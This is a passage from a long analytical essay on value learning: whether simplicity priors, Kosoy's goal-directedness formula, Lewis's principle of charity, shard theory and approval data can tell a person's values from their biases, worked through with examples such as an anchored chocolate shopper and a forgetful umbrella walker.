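Kokotajlo is therefore right that the theorem doesn't settle which pair a simplicity prior will favour. If the prior favours the wrong pair, no amount of observed behaviour can correct it, as Armstrong argues.

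Shah also thought that if N different splits have about the same complexity as the correct one, the chance that the correct one is the simplest is about 1 in N, and that N is probably very large. Kokotajlo replied that many of these rivals will be the correct theory with some twist added, which makes them longer, so a search for the simplest theory won't select them. This seems right for any single rival of that kind, but a large group of them can still matter. A thousand rivals that are each 10 bits longer together have nearly as much prior probability as the original. His reply also doesn't apply to rivals unrelated to the intended pair, some of which may be shorter.

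### A brain with no planner in it

Shah had a more direct reason to expect some splits to be simpler than the intended one. He said he would be astonished if people's behaviour were really driven by a reward function in their heads that they were trying to maximise. Physics may well run on simple laws that hold whatever the initial conditions, and a simplicity prior could pick those out. But the shortest program for a person's behaviour probably describes a brain, and that program may not divide into a planner and a reward function.

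Kokotajlo expected much the same. He thought a better science of the mind would explain behaviour with many components, and that people would then have to argue about which ones a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to surpass. Armstrong says the split isn't a natural fact about the world. He compares it to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we treat something as having beliefs and desires because it is useful.

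Suppose the shortest program for the shopper's behaviour is a description of her brain that takes a billion bits. A wrapper of 100 bits turns this description into a degenerate pair. Turning it into the intended pair instead requires an account of which influences on her choices are values and which are errors. If that account takes 10,000 bits, roughly the length of 200 words of ordinary text, the intended pair is only about 0.001% longer than the degenerate one, but 2^9,900 times less probable under a simplicity prior.

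This is probably the best reason to believe Conjecture 9, although it isn't one of the three that Armstrong and Mindermann give. It isn't a proof, since nobody knows what the shortest program looks like. A brain may contain something that resembles a reward function, such as a system that signals pleasure, but a machine that took this signal for the person's values could go badly wrong. A commenter on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a machine that observes how happy people are after taking heroin, and infers that everyone wants heroin and that those who have never tried it are making a mistake. With a suitable model of human error, this account can fit people's behaviour as well as the ordinary one does.

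If the intended pair is far from the simplest, excluding the degenerate pairs by hand won't help much. Armstrong estimated that two bits of extra information would exclude all the standard ones, but other wrong pairs would take their place. His example is someone who is almost fully rational but has an "anti-anchoring" bias, and so names prices far from any number they have just heard. This description is false of people, but it is probably still simpler than a true one, which has to include all their other biases. If we kept excluding wrong pairs until only the intended one was left, we would in effect have specified it ourselves. Kokotajlo answered that if the intended pair is the simplest, there are no simpler pairs to exclude. That is true, but if the shortest program is an undivided brain, many pairs will be simpler than the intended one.

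### Charging for running time

Kokotajlo also suspected that length alone is the wrong measure for finite minds, because some very short programs are absurd. One such program might simulate a universe with simple laws until intelligent beings evolve there. These beings could run their own simulations, work out how a particular person in our universe behaves, and write out that person's policy in enormous flaming letters. The program would then only need to find and read the letters. This might be the shortest program that produces the person's behaviour, even though it would contain nothing like the person's mind.

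A prior that penalises running time might exclude such programs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures in an appendix:

Kt(p, R) = length of the two programs + log(running time)

KT(p, R) = length of the two programs + running time

In each case the running time is how long it takes to apply the planner to the reward function. With logarithms to base 2, doubling the running time adds one bit to Kt, while every step adds one bit to KT. If simulating the other universe takes 2^200 steps, that adds only 200 bits to Kt, so the program could still have a lower Kt than a billion-bit description of a brain. But it adds 2^200 bits to KT, which rules the program out.

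Neither measure removes the degenerate pairs, because a wrapper around a policy can be both fast and short. Kokotajlo accepted that the proof still applies, but replied that his hypothesis might too, so the intended pair could be the best generator of the policy once computation time is counted. Shah was no more optimistic about a speed prior than about an ordinary simplicity prior.

A heavy penalty on time could even make things worse. Suppose a planner compares a million plans before each choice, and a set of fixed habits would produce the same behaviour immediately. The comparison adds about 20 bits to Kt but at least a million to KT. Unless the habits take a million more bits to write down than the planner does, they will be simpler under KT, and they contain no plans or goals to learn from.

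### The ostentatious donor

Kokotajlo did find one case where people seem to use Occam's razor to infer what someone wants. A man says he cares about the poor, but he gives little, makes sure that others notice, and chooses charities that don't achieve much. Perhaps he does care, and a separate excuse explains each of these facts. Or perhaps he wants other people, and himself, to believe that he cares. With enough excuses both accounts fit his behaviour equally well, but the second is much simpler. If we conclude for that reason that he doesn't care about the poor, we have used simplicity to infer a preference. But if we think the more complex account could still be true, simplicity isn't enough to tell us what he wants. Kokotajlo leaned towards the view that we do use simplicity here, but noted that a single case could at most refute the claim that Occam's razor is sufficient, and could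 never establish it.

We do reason like this, often correctly. But both accounts already rely on a lot of assumptions about people, such as that they like to be well thought of and easily deceive themselves. A third account is that the man wants to do exactly what he does, including making each small donation. This account needs no excuses and, by the theorem, is close to the simplest, yet nobody would consider it. Simplicity helps us choose between the first two only because we have already used what we know about people to rule out the third.

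The choice would greatly affect what a machine acting for him should do. It should quietly send his money to the most effective charity it can find if he cares about the poor, but get his name on a building if he cares only about how he appears. A man who is vain about his giving may also care about the people it is meant to help, and he would have good reason to object if the machine abandoned them because vanity alone was a shorter explanation of his behaviour.

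## Simplicity priors on the utility function alone

Most of the problems so far come from leaving the planner unconstrained. An observer could instead decide in advance how people turn values into actions, and use simplicity only to choose among utility functions. The observer might assume a particular planner, such as noisy rationality, or measure how well the person's policy serves each candidate utility function and prefer simple candidates that it serves well. Either approach rules out several degenerate explanations, but neither has a good way of recognising a mistake that someone makes consistently.

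### Assuming a planner

An observer who assumes that a person is noisily rational rules out both the planner that ignores reward and the planner that minimises it. Different utility functions then predict different behaviour, so the observer can learn something about the person's utility function by watching. But a person who keeps making the same mistake will still mislead the observer, and a simplicity prior on the utility function does little to help.

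Suppose that on mornings with a 30% chance of rain, taking an umbrella is better for the forgetful walker by 1 unit of utility, but she takes it on only 10 of 100 such mornings. An observer who assumes noisy rationality with β = 3 would expect her to take it on about 95. He compares her true utility function with a rival in which umbrellas are a worse nuisance, so that leaving the umbrella at home is better by 0.73 units. Her record is about 2^350 times more probable under the rival. A simplicity prior could outweigh this only if the rival took about 350 more bits to write down, but the two functions differ in only one number. After another 100 mornings like these, the rival would need to be about 700 bits longer.

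Letting the observer estimate β doesn't solve this. Under the true utility function, any positive β makes the better option the more likely choice, so his best fit is β = 0, which treats her choices as coin tosses. The rival utility function still makes the record about 2^53 times more probable.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau et al., 2018) uses a fixed planner to infer whether a system has goals. According to *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), the method combines a simplicity prior over utility functions with an "ε-greedy" planner, which acts at random a small fraction ε of the time and otherwise takes the best action. The result is a probability that the system is an agent rather than "just a device". The method could describe the forgetful walker as an agent who prefers to leave her umbrella behind and acts at random on a fifth of mornings, or as a device that usually leaves umbrellas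 behind. It would not find in either case that she wanted the umbrella and forgot it.

### Doing better than the person

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano explains why this matters in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In his "easy" problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, and must find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He considers even this problem wide open.

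Researchers normally improve a model by making it predict more accurately. A perfectly accurate model of the walker would predict exactly when she forgets her umbrella, so a machine that acted on its predictions would only imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine must sometimes act differently, and Christiano argues that a model of her mistakes determines when. He therefore calls the error model "the main affair".

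The error models he found in use were simple, such as noisy rationality or random noise in the observations. These work well enough in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, where people are roughly rational, but he doubts they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that describing all the ways people fall short of rationality is any easier than describing their behaviour completely. Ordinary machine learning can't learn the description from data, because predictive accuracy doesn't show which part of a decision was good. Cognitive science might provide an answer, but he thinks it is more likely to show that the question wasn't well defined.

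I think the claim that accuracy leads only to imitation is slightly too strong, since a machine can also outperform someone by having better information. If it has learned how much the walker dislikes getting wet and has a better weather forecast than she does, it can make better choices for her than she would, even without a model of her mistakes. But it must first have the right utility function, and the example of the forgetful walker shows how a wrong error model leads it to infer a wrong one.

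### How well a policy serves a utility function

Kosoy's proposal doesn't require a detailed planner. It is part of a plan for a machine that identifies its user and then maximises the user's utility function. *PreDCA*, another writer's summary of a talk she gave on the plan, contains the formula. If π is the person's policy and π′ is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution, the probability that the person has utility function U is proportional to

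2^(−K(U)) / Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)].

U(π) is the utility that following π would produce. The numerator is the usual simplicity prior. The denominator is the probability that a random policy does at least as well on U as the person's policy, so a utility function gains weight when the person's policy does unusually well on it.

The formula is easier to use in bits, with g(U) defined as −log₂ Pr[U(π′) ≥ U(π)]. If choosing by coin toss on each of ten mornings would do at least as well as the walker only one time in 1,024, then g is 10. The weight of U is proportional to 2^(g(U) − K(U)), so an extra bit of complexity increases the weight only if it raises g by more than 1.

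Kosoy has described the formula as her best guess after thinking about it briefly. She is far from confident in it but fairly optimistic that something similar is correct. The formula takes the person's beliefs as given, because calculating U(π) requires probabilities for the outcomes of π. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her 2023 account of her research programme, she proposes a related measure for finding beliefs and a utility function together, but suggests starting with the case where beliefs are known.

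### The degenerate utility functions

Suppose the walker chooses correctly on 1,000 mornings, and her true utility function takes 100 bits to write down. With coin tosses as the baseline, only one policy in 2^1,000 does as well, so g is 1,000 and g − K is 900.

**A constant utility function** is very short, perhaps 10 bits. But every policy does equally well under it, so the probability in the denominator is 1 and g is 0. Its total is −10, which puts it behind the true utility function by a factor of 2^910.

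**The negated utility function**, −U, takes only a few more bits to describe than U, so a simplicity prior over planner-reward pairs couldn't reliably reject it. It scores very badly under this formula because the walker's policy is the worst possible one by −U. Every random policy does at least as well, so g is again 0. The inferred sign depends on the formula's assumption that people do better than chance at getting what they want. The sign would be wrong for someone who did worse than chance, such as a gambler who increases his losses whenever he tries to win them back.

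**"Do what the policy does"** is harder to exclude. This utility function gives 1 for following π exactly and 0 for anything else. Only one policy in 2^1,000 scores 1, so g is 1,000. The walker's policy is simple, so suppose it takes 60 bits to describe and the wrapper around it takes 10. Subtracting these from g leaves 930, which is 30 bits more than the true utility function gets.

The problem arises because the baseline policies are chosen by coin tosses, which almost never follow a simple rule, so any simple behaviour looks like a great achievement. A stone that lies still for 1,000 mornings would get a high g for the goal of lying still. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which sets out the theory behind Kosoy's plan, recommends drawing the random policies from a simplicity prior instead. A 60-bit policy then has a probability of about 2^(−60), which limits its g to about 60 for every utility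 function. The score for "Do what the policy does" falls to 60 − 70 = −10. In general, g and the complexity penalty for this utility function are both roughly K(π), so they cancel. Kosoy notes in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that contrived utility functions of this kind will typically fail her related criterion too.

The correction also lowers the weight of the true utility function, because the walker's policy is now too simple to justify attributing a 100-bit utility function to her. Someone's policy must be much more complex than her utility function for the formula to attribute that function to her with confidence. But this may never happen if programs have unlimited running time. A program that searches through all policies and follows the best one for U is only slightly longer than the shortest description of U, so the probability that a random program does as well as possible by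 U is at least 2^(−K(U) − c), for some small c. Therefore g(U) is at most K(U) + c.

Kosoy's answer, in earlier work on measuring goal-directed behaviour, was to charge policies for running time as well as length. Chess shows why this helps. The rules and the aim of winning are short, but a player who must move within a minute can't search every possible game, and few short programs play well at that speed. (She later found that a measure based on length alone can also work if the agent's beliefs come from a prior that no program can compute, because then no short program can find the best policy.)

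The table compares g − K for the four utility functions. The chess figures use assumed values of 5,000 bits to describe wanting to win, a 2^(−50,000) probability that a random program plays as well as this player, and 60,000 bits to describe her exact policy.

| Utility function | Walker, coin-toss baseline | Walker, simplicity baseline | Chess player, baseline that also charges for time |
|---|---|---|---|
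| The true one | 1,000 − 100 = 900 | 60 − 100 = −40 | 50,000 − 5,000 = 45,000 |
| Constant | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 − 10 = −10 |
| The true one, negated | 0 − 110 = −110 | 0 − 110 = −110 | 0 − 5,010 = −5,010 |
| "Do what the policy does" | 1,000 − 70 = 930 | 60 − 70 = −10 | 60,000 − 60,010 = −10 |

So when someone pursues a simple goal with a lot of skill, the formula ranks that goal far above all three degenerate utility functions. The simplicity prior over pairs could not do this.

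*Measuring Goal-Directedness* uses maximum entropy instead. For each achievable level of utility, it finds the most random policy that reaches that level, which gives a family of policies with varying degrees of noise. A policy is goal-directed with respect to U to the extent that some member of this family predicts it well. If the walker takes her umbrella on 95% of wet-looking mornings, the best member of the family predicts her choices about 0.71 bits per morning better than a coin toss would. If she takes it on 50% of them, the improvement is 0.

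This measure can't distinguish a utility function U from its negative, −U. The most random policy that achieves a utility of 5 by U is also the most random one that achieves −5 by −U, so the two functions have the same family of policies and the same score. A walker who leaves her umbrella behind 95% of the time would also score 0.71. That is reasonable for measuring how strongly U organises someone's behaviour, but a machine meant to help her must also determine whether she is pursuing U or −U.

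### When a bias counts as a value

Kosoy's formula handles the degenerate cases well, but ordinary human error is a harder test. Let U be the utility function a person would endorse on reflection, and let U′ be the same function with one of her biases added as if it were a value. If the addition raises K by 50 bits and g by 200, then g − K rises by 150, and the formula favours U′ over U by a factor of 2^150, more than 10^45 to 1. This is a derivation from the formula, not a published result.

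A bias that affects only 3% of someone's choices can produce a gain of 200 bits. Suppose someone makes 1,000 equally important yes-or-no choices and serves U in 968 of them. In the other 32, she always takes a little now over a lot more later. A policy chosen by coin tosses would do at least as well by U with a probability of about 2^(−799). Under U′, which counts her impatience as a value, all 1,000 of her choices are correct, so the probability is 2^(−1,000), a gain of about 200 bits.

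Watching her for longer makes the problem worse. If she makes 10,000 choices in the same proportions, the gain is about 2,000 bits, while describing her impatience still takes 50 bits.

Now suppose her mistake is confusion about one friend's address, which also takes 50 bits to describe but affects only three of the 1,000 choices. Counting it as a value would raise g by only about 27 bits, so the formula correctly treats it as an error. The biases most likely to be mistaken for values are therefore simple and pervasive, and steep discounting of the future is an obvious candidate. Lowering the discount factor is a small change to a utility function, but it can affect almost everything a person does about money, health and work.

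The same arithmetic can discard real values. If a promise to a dying friend takes 50 bits to describe and determines only three choices in 1,000, the formula will classify keeping it as an error. The calculation does not depend on whether the person would regret the impatience or stand by the promise.

These figures use the coin-toss baseline, which gave too much credit to simple patterns. With a baseline of short programs, adding a reflex such as anchoring takes about as many bits in a policy as in a utility function, so the gain and the added complexity roughly cancel. This is an improvement, but the formula then gives nearly the same score whether the reflex is treated as a value or as an error. The problem is probably worse for impatience, because people don't just give in to it by reflex. If someone plans her week around immediate pleasures and is good at getting them, few short, fast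 programs could match her policy by the standard of U′, so the gain can still be far more than 50 bits.

Christiano raised a more general doubt when Kosoy was first developing the idea. She had suggested looking for the utility function by which an agent scores as most intelligent, and he was sceptical that this would produce a satisfactory one. His example was a committee, from which we presumably want some fair compromise between its members. He didn't see how to find that compromise by asking which preferences the committee satisfies most effectively.

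Kosoy replied that if the members cooperate efficiently, their joint choices maximise a weighted sum of their utility functions, so the method would recover a compromise. Christiano objected that this assumed away the difficulty, since almost no real committee is efficient. The bias calculation supports Christiano, because a committee that argues every week and then adjourns serves the goal of adjourning extremely well, and that goal has a very short description.

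### Limits on computation and other replies

One reply is to judge people by what they could have achieved with the computing power they have. We can tell that a chess player who misses a combination twelve moves deep doesn't want to lose, because no player with her speed and memory would reliably find it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy attributes much irrationality to some mixture of limited computation or information, errors that disappear in the long run, and random noise.

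In her exchange with Christiano, Kosoy gave the example of someone who at first believes that homeopathy works. If they have to choose a pill immediately, they take the homeopathic one. If they have time to think through what a trial showed, they take whichever pill the evidence favours. An observer who models this person as short of time, and as starting with some odd beliefs about what follows from what, can infer that they want the pill that works. Kosoy acknowledged the risk of overfitting, since an observer who can adjust both the beliefs and the utility function might explain almost any behaviour, but she expected the right formalism to strike a good balance.

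This reply works for mistakes that are hard to avoid. It is much less convincing for impatience, because valuing next year at 95% of this year takes no more computation than valuing it at 50%. The reply would apply if people are impatient because the future is hard to imagine, but to show this, an observer would need evidence about how people think as well as what they choose.

Kosoy also argues that we can recognise irrationality because learning about it changes what people do. The impatient person's complete policy includes what she would do after reading about discounting, even if she never reads about it. If she would then set up automatic payments into a pension, that choice counts in favour of U. This is probably the most promising reply, but it depends on how much weight the calculation gives to such situations, and many people who know they are impatient don't change their behaviour.

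People also often discount inconsistently, which raises another problem. Many would rather have £110 in 31 days than £100 in 30, but would take £100 today over £110 tomorrow. No single, stable utility function over dated payments fits both choices if the person applies the same trade-off whenever the payments are due. Kosoy says the theory may need extending to cover this, but suggests it may also work unchanged, because a person's successive selves could cooperate well enough to act as one agent. Some people manage this, for example by locking their savings away, but we call the pattern a bias largely because people so often fail to.

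Even for ideal agents, it isn't clear how precisely behaviour determines a utility function under this approach. Kosoy conjectured that if one policy is optimal for two utility functions, those functions must be equivalent in a certain weak sense. She later marked the conjecture as false in that form, though other versions might be true.

Kosoy also points out a tension that recalls Christiano's argument. An observer can expect to infer someone's utility function almost perfectly only as her policy approaches the optimum, which leaves little room for improvement. For anyone less capable, errors in the inferred function might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy's solution is to give the machine an advantage that the person lacks, such as more observations or faster computation. A machine that has correctly inferred U can then help her achieve what she was already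 trying to achieve, but one that has inferred U′ will use the same advantage to pursue U′ and spend her pension.

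## Assumptions that tell a value from a bias

We can't tell from the impatient woman's choices whether her impatience is a value or a mistake, and preferring simple utility functions may give the wrong answer. Her friends will still have an opinion, and if a number on a poster led her to overpay for chocolate, nearly all of them would call that a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their impossibility result applies to people as well as machines, so if people often agree about one another's errors, they must share some prior beliefs that they didn't learn by watching behaviour. These beliefs, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, are about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

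### How much an assumption can settle

A few such assumptions are enough to separate value from bias in the shopper who pays up to £3.20 for chocolate after seeing a high number and up to £1.20 after a low one. First, assume that a number on a poster can't change what chocolate is worth to anyone. This rules out a taste for chocolate after high numbers, as well as the account on which she wants whatever she does and its double negative. If we also assume that she does better than chance at getting what she wants, she can't be indifferent to everything. She must then have an anchoring bias, but the bar could still be worth any amount between her two limits. Assuming that high and low numbers shift her limit by equal amounts puts the bar's value at the midpoint, £2.20, so she should always buy at £2. Her behaviour supports none of these assumptions, since it would be the same if all of them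 were false.

The comparison with Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" is slightly loose, because what the shopper wants looks like a fact about her. Calling her anchoring a mistake is partly a prediction about what she would say if she thought it over, which observation could in principle confirm. But it is also advice that anyone helping her should ignore the poster's effect. To get from the prediction to the advice, someone has to decide that her considered opinion counts for more than her purchases. Hume thought an "ought" requires this kind of further premise.

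### A few labels and everything people have written

Nobody could write down every normative assumption that people rely on, so it matters how much a machine could learn from a short list. In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong (2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario. In the optimistic one, designers give a machine a few labelled examples, such as a story in which anchoring is a bias, or a statement that people often don't think of options they have never seen. The machine generalises from these to its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which closely match ours.

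The labels contain far too little information to separate all of a person's values from their biases. Armstrong hopes that they would let a machine use the much larger amount of information in psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels. Without the labels, a machine can treat all this writing as more behaviour to predict. One of the simplest explanations of an article about anchoring is that its author is perfectly rational and wanted to type those words. The machine can explain the article this way without believing it, just as we can explain a dishonest politician's speech without believing it. Adding the complete policy of every human being wouldn't help, because the same explanation covers everyone. A machine that already has a rough idea of what a bias is could read the article as a source of facts about biases.

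In the pessimistic scenario, values and biases are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Anchoring is formally very close to a taste, but it has little in common with hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one knew all along. "Bias" might then be a word like "weed", which groups plants that have nothing in common except that gardeners don't want them. Armstrong adds that brains reuse the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral judgements about purity draw on disgust. A machine would then classify cases near its examples correctly but make large errors elsewhere, and each correction would extend its accuracy only a little. Making it more intelligent wouldn't help, because its instructions don't determine the answer.

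Reading more wouldn't necessarily help either. Armstrong gives the example of a remark attributed to Herodotus, that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. To infer preferences from it, a reader has to ask whether the quotation is genuine, what its author had lived through and how much he was exaggerating. Answering these questions requires already understanding what people believe and want. The machine might try to copy this ability from a human brain, but it would first have to identify which part of the brain's activity is that ability, and the same two scenarios would arise again.

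### The principle of charity

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem since the 1960s, when W. V. Quine asked how a translator could make sense of a wholly unknown language. He advised that if a translation makes the speakers say something absurd, the translation is probably wrong. Donald Davidson developed this into a general principle of charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Donald Davidson* divides the principle into coherence, which means interpreting people as mostly consistent, and correspondence, which means interpreting them as mostly responding to the same features of the world as we do.

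The philosopher David Lewis, in *Radical Interpretation* (1974), extended the problem to desires. He imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his brain state, his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asks what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis is asking how the physical facts determine the answer, not how anyone could find it out in practice. The observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof knows less than Lewis assumes we know about Karl.

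He proposes six constraints. Four mainly concern language, such as the requirement that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he is disposed to say. The other two matter most for inferring his values. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. The Principle of Charity requires us to credit him with the beliefs that our own way of learning would have produced from his evidence. It also requires that the same basic values could lead to both our desires, given our beliefs, and his, given his. These values need only match approximately, because his upbringing may have given him different tastes, such as a liking for raw eel.

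Together these constraints could separate the two people who leave offerings for an ancestor's ghost. If Karl grew up among sceptics and has never seen evidence of ghosts, we should charitably assume he thinks they are unlikely to exist. His offerings then show that he would care a great deal about pleasing a ghost if there were one. This solves the problem that bets couldn't, but only by assuming that Karl draws much the same conclusions from evidence as we do.

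Lewis also thinks such assumptions have authority because they are common-sense platitudes that define the words "belief" and "desire". Whatever Karl's desires are, they must more or less fit these platitudes. On this view, the hypothesis that someone always picks the option she wants least is worse than unlikely, because whatever she is minimising isn't what we call a desire.

Elliott (2023), in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that Lewis's account leaves room for error because it requires only "near-enough" rationality, which makes people more rational than not. Elliott adds that Lewis usually interpreted a person's beliefs and desires as one system, and that he expected common sense to give no definite answer in many unusual cases. People can live with this because they seldom meet such cases, but a powerful machine might create them every day.

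For the shopper, the two main constraints conflict. Rationalization favours saying she has a taste for chocolate after high numbers, because that gives her a good reason for every purchase. Charity counts against it, because we don't have that taste and nothing in her past would have given it to her. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation fits every constraint, different compromises can give different answers, and he mentions the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He refused to accept that two different interpretations of someone's beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If anyone proved that they could, he wrote, this would show only that we hadn't yet found all the constraints. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't refute him, since it uses none of his constraints. But behaviour that shows a bias by definition doesn't fit the person's desires, so the cases that matter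 here are the ones where Lewis accepted that different compromises can give different answers.

In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis says he was wrong to consider Karl alone, and compares him to a faulty pocket calculator. We know what a state of its hardware means from what that state does in other calculators of the same model, even if it does something different in this one. Similarly, Karl's attitudes are the ones assigned by whatever scheme works best for his kind as a whole. This works well for recognising unusual errors, such as those of a person with a brain injury. It is less useful for recognising anchoring or impatience as errors, because most people have them too.

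A more familiar worry is that charity makes strangers look like ourselves. *The Belief-Desire Model of Motivation* asks whether we can ever understand people on their own terms or must always fit their behaviour to our preconceptions. Lewis admits that charity relies on our own opinion of what people ought to want, and asks whether we should instead use an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply for a philosopher interpreting one man, but a machine built on one culture's idea of good sense could apply that idea to everyone. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, denies that interpretation requires charity. He argues that if it did, sceptical doubts about the external world couldn't arise, which he considers absurd. His argument challenges the claim that charity is a necessary truth about beliefs. A machine could still use charity as a rule that usually works, but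 it would need a way to detect when the rule fails.

### Cleaning up preferences

Economists have reason to separate values from errors because they judge policies by how well they satisfy people's preferences. In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that starts from choices alone. They describe each choice by the available options and a frame, which is any feature of the situation that affects the choice but shouldn't affect how good the options are. One option is unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame.

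The shopper buys chocolate at £1 and declines it at £4 under either poster, so her ranking is clear at both prices. At £2 her choice depends on the poster, and the method gives no ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to resolve some of these cases by discarding choices that psychological evidence makes suspect, such as those where the person misread the options. This would help with the forgetful walker if there were evidence that she hadn't thought of the umbrella on the mornings she left it behind. It is harder to apply to the shopper, who saw both the price and the chocolate clearly. Observing her without a poster would give a single answer, but the analyst would have to assume that people choose better without posters.

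Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticised this approach in 2016, calling it "preference purification". They argued that many behavioural economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell, which distorts the agent's wishes before they become actions. Psychologists have found no such agent, and removing a person's errors needn't reveal one. For instance, someone may want cake when the cafeteria displays cake first, and fruit when it displays fruit first. Giving that person perfect memory, attention and logic would not obviously change this, because neither desire comes from a mistake in reasoning.

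The objection is much stronger against anyone who wants a complete utility function for a machine to maximise than against Bernheim and Rangel, who don't need an inner agent and accept that some rankings will be missing. After the machine has corrected every error in this man's memory and logic, there may still be no fact about whether he prefers cake, and the machine will have to choose the order of the display on some other basis.

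### Looking inside

A machine might infer values better with access to the brain. In a follow-up to his two scenarios, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge also covers the agent's internal algorithm, but without labels on its parts. Structured white-box knowledge adds the labels, so we know which part contains beliefs and which contains preferences.

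Different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and Armstrong thinks simplicity is often a good way to choose between them. But he argues that simplicity doesn't help us label an algorithm's parts. If one part of a brain receives information from the senses and passes something on to the part that selects actions, we could call it "beliefs" or "preferences" without changing how the parts connect. We could also shrink the beliefs and preferences to wires and call everything else the action selector. This labelling is simpler than a sensible one because we don't have to say where each part ends, and it amounts to the planner that ignores reward.

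Armstrong's remedy is to assume more about what the labels mean. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, sudden changes in preference should usually accompany a personal crisis, and a red face and shouting should indicate anger. With enough such conditions, perhaps only something that is clearly a preference could satisfy them all. One commenter replied that a simplicity prior might be enough to identify the right parts, because programs with well-separated parts are often shorter. For example, when two hockey teams switch ends between periods, a description that lists each team's goal separately needs only one change. Armstrong accepted that this might also be true of people and that researchers would have to investigate it.

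The alignment researcher Alex Turner rejects the division of a person into a reward function and a separate planner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), by the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), summarises the theory he developed with Quintin Pope. They hold that human values are influences on decisions, called shards, and that each shard forms through reward and becomes active in certain contexts. For example, a friend's smile is rewarding, so the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit, and this gradually builds an influence in favour of friendship.

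In a comment on Demski's post about pointers, Turner says it makes no sense to claim that part of you hates ice cream but perversely always pushes you to buy some. He thinks an influence that pushes you towards ice cream is simply a desire for ice cream. If he is right, brains don't contain negated planners, and nobody needs a prior to rule them out.

This is a good reply to the sign flip, but it makes ordinary errors harder to describe. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, discusses an experiment in which children receive whichever tray of treats they don't point at. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats, though they know this means they will get the tray with two. Something in them pushes towards the choice that brings fewer treats, but nobody would conclude that they want fewer. Turner could answer that this influence formed when reaching for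 treats brought treats, so its history shows what it is for. But then a value is more than an influence on decisions, and someone must decide which parts of its history count. *Shard Theory* raises a separate objection, that the theory leaves out top-down influences on learning. For example, someone who adopts a general principle after thinking about it might change many of her attitudes at once.

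Brain research offers distinctions that behaviour conceals. Sotala reports that "wanting" something and "liking" it depend on different neural processes, and that interventions can suppress one without affecting the other. An addict may want a drug intensely without liking it much. Sotala tentatively suggests that a machine should look for values mainly in what people like, because wanting without liking seems closer to compulsion. This rule would probably classify many addictions correctly. But the measurements show only that there are two processes, and the view that liking matters more is a normative assumption. The rule might also discount a promise that someone feels bound to keep but takes no pleasure in keeping.

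### What people do and what they approve of

People also judge actions, including their own, and they often disapprove of what they do. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives this as a reason for not relying on demonstrations alone. It cites research on driving by Basu and colleagues, whose participants wanted a self-driving car to be more cautious than they were. Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, proposed using the difference between action and approval to detect bias. He assumes that the same beliefs and preferences underlie both, but that different processes turn them into an action or a judgement. Under this assumption, any difference between what people do and what they approve of comes from those processes and is therefore bias.

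Suppose the impatient woman saves 5% of her pay but says that people in her position should save 15%. If her preferences are the same in both cases, at least one figure is biased. The 5% could be too low because spending is tempting, or the 15% could be too high because she wants to sound prudent and would be content with 5%. Both could also be biased, and the right figure for her might be 10%. Comparing the two figures measures only the difference between their biases, so any bias they share cancels out. For example, if the shopper judges her purchase while still looking at the poster, the number on it may affect her judgement as well as the purchase.

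Martin expected that a machine would still need labels, though perhaps far fewer than with one source of information. He also noted that the method fails if preferences differ more between action and approval than biases do. Learning from approval also requires assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) point out that any method of learning a reward from people's stated preferences assumes a model of how people form those preferences, and that a poor model risks a poor approximation of the reward. They studied whether researchers could instead influence people to express their preferences in a way that fits the model.

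One way to tell a value from a bias is to give what a person approves of priority over what they do. Armstrong's research agenda does something similar on a larger scale. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's research agenda v0.9*, the agenda collects simple judgements that one thing is better than another, along with the mental picture in which the person made each judgement. It then sorts the judgements by level, ranking preferences about one's preferences above ordinary preferences, and combines them from the top down. An addict's wish not to want the drug would therefore rank above the wish for the drug.

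This ordering works for the addict, but it isn't always right. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wicked and that he should turn Jim in. A machine that took what Huck approves of as his real values, and his actions as weakness, would help him betray his friend. Nearly all readers think his actions express the better part of him, but they don't learn this from the difference between his actions and what he approves of alone.

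### Inferring values from other values

The methods so far infer each value separately, from an action, a brain or a judgement. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that this ignores the connections between values. He has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin or seen the cousin react to a scorpion, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want one in the bedroom tonight. He can infer this from wishes that nearly everyone has, such as the wish to stay healthy.

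He represents the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x), where the sum runs over the other outcomes x that o affects.

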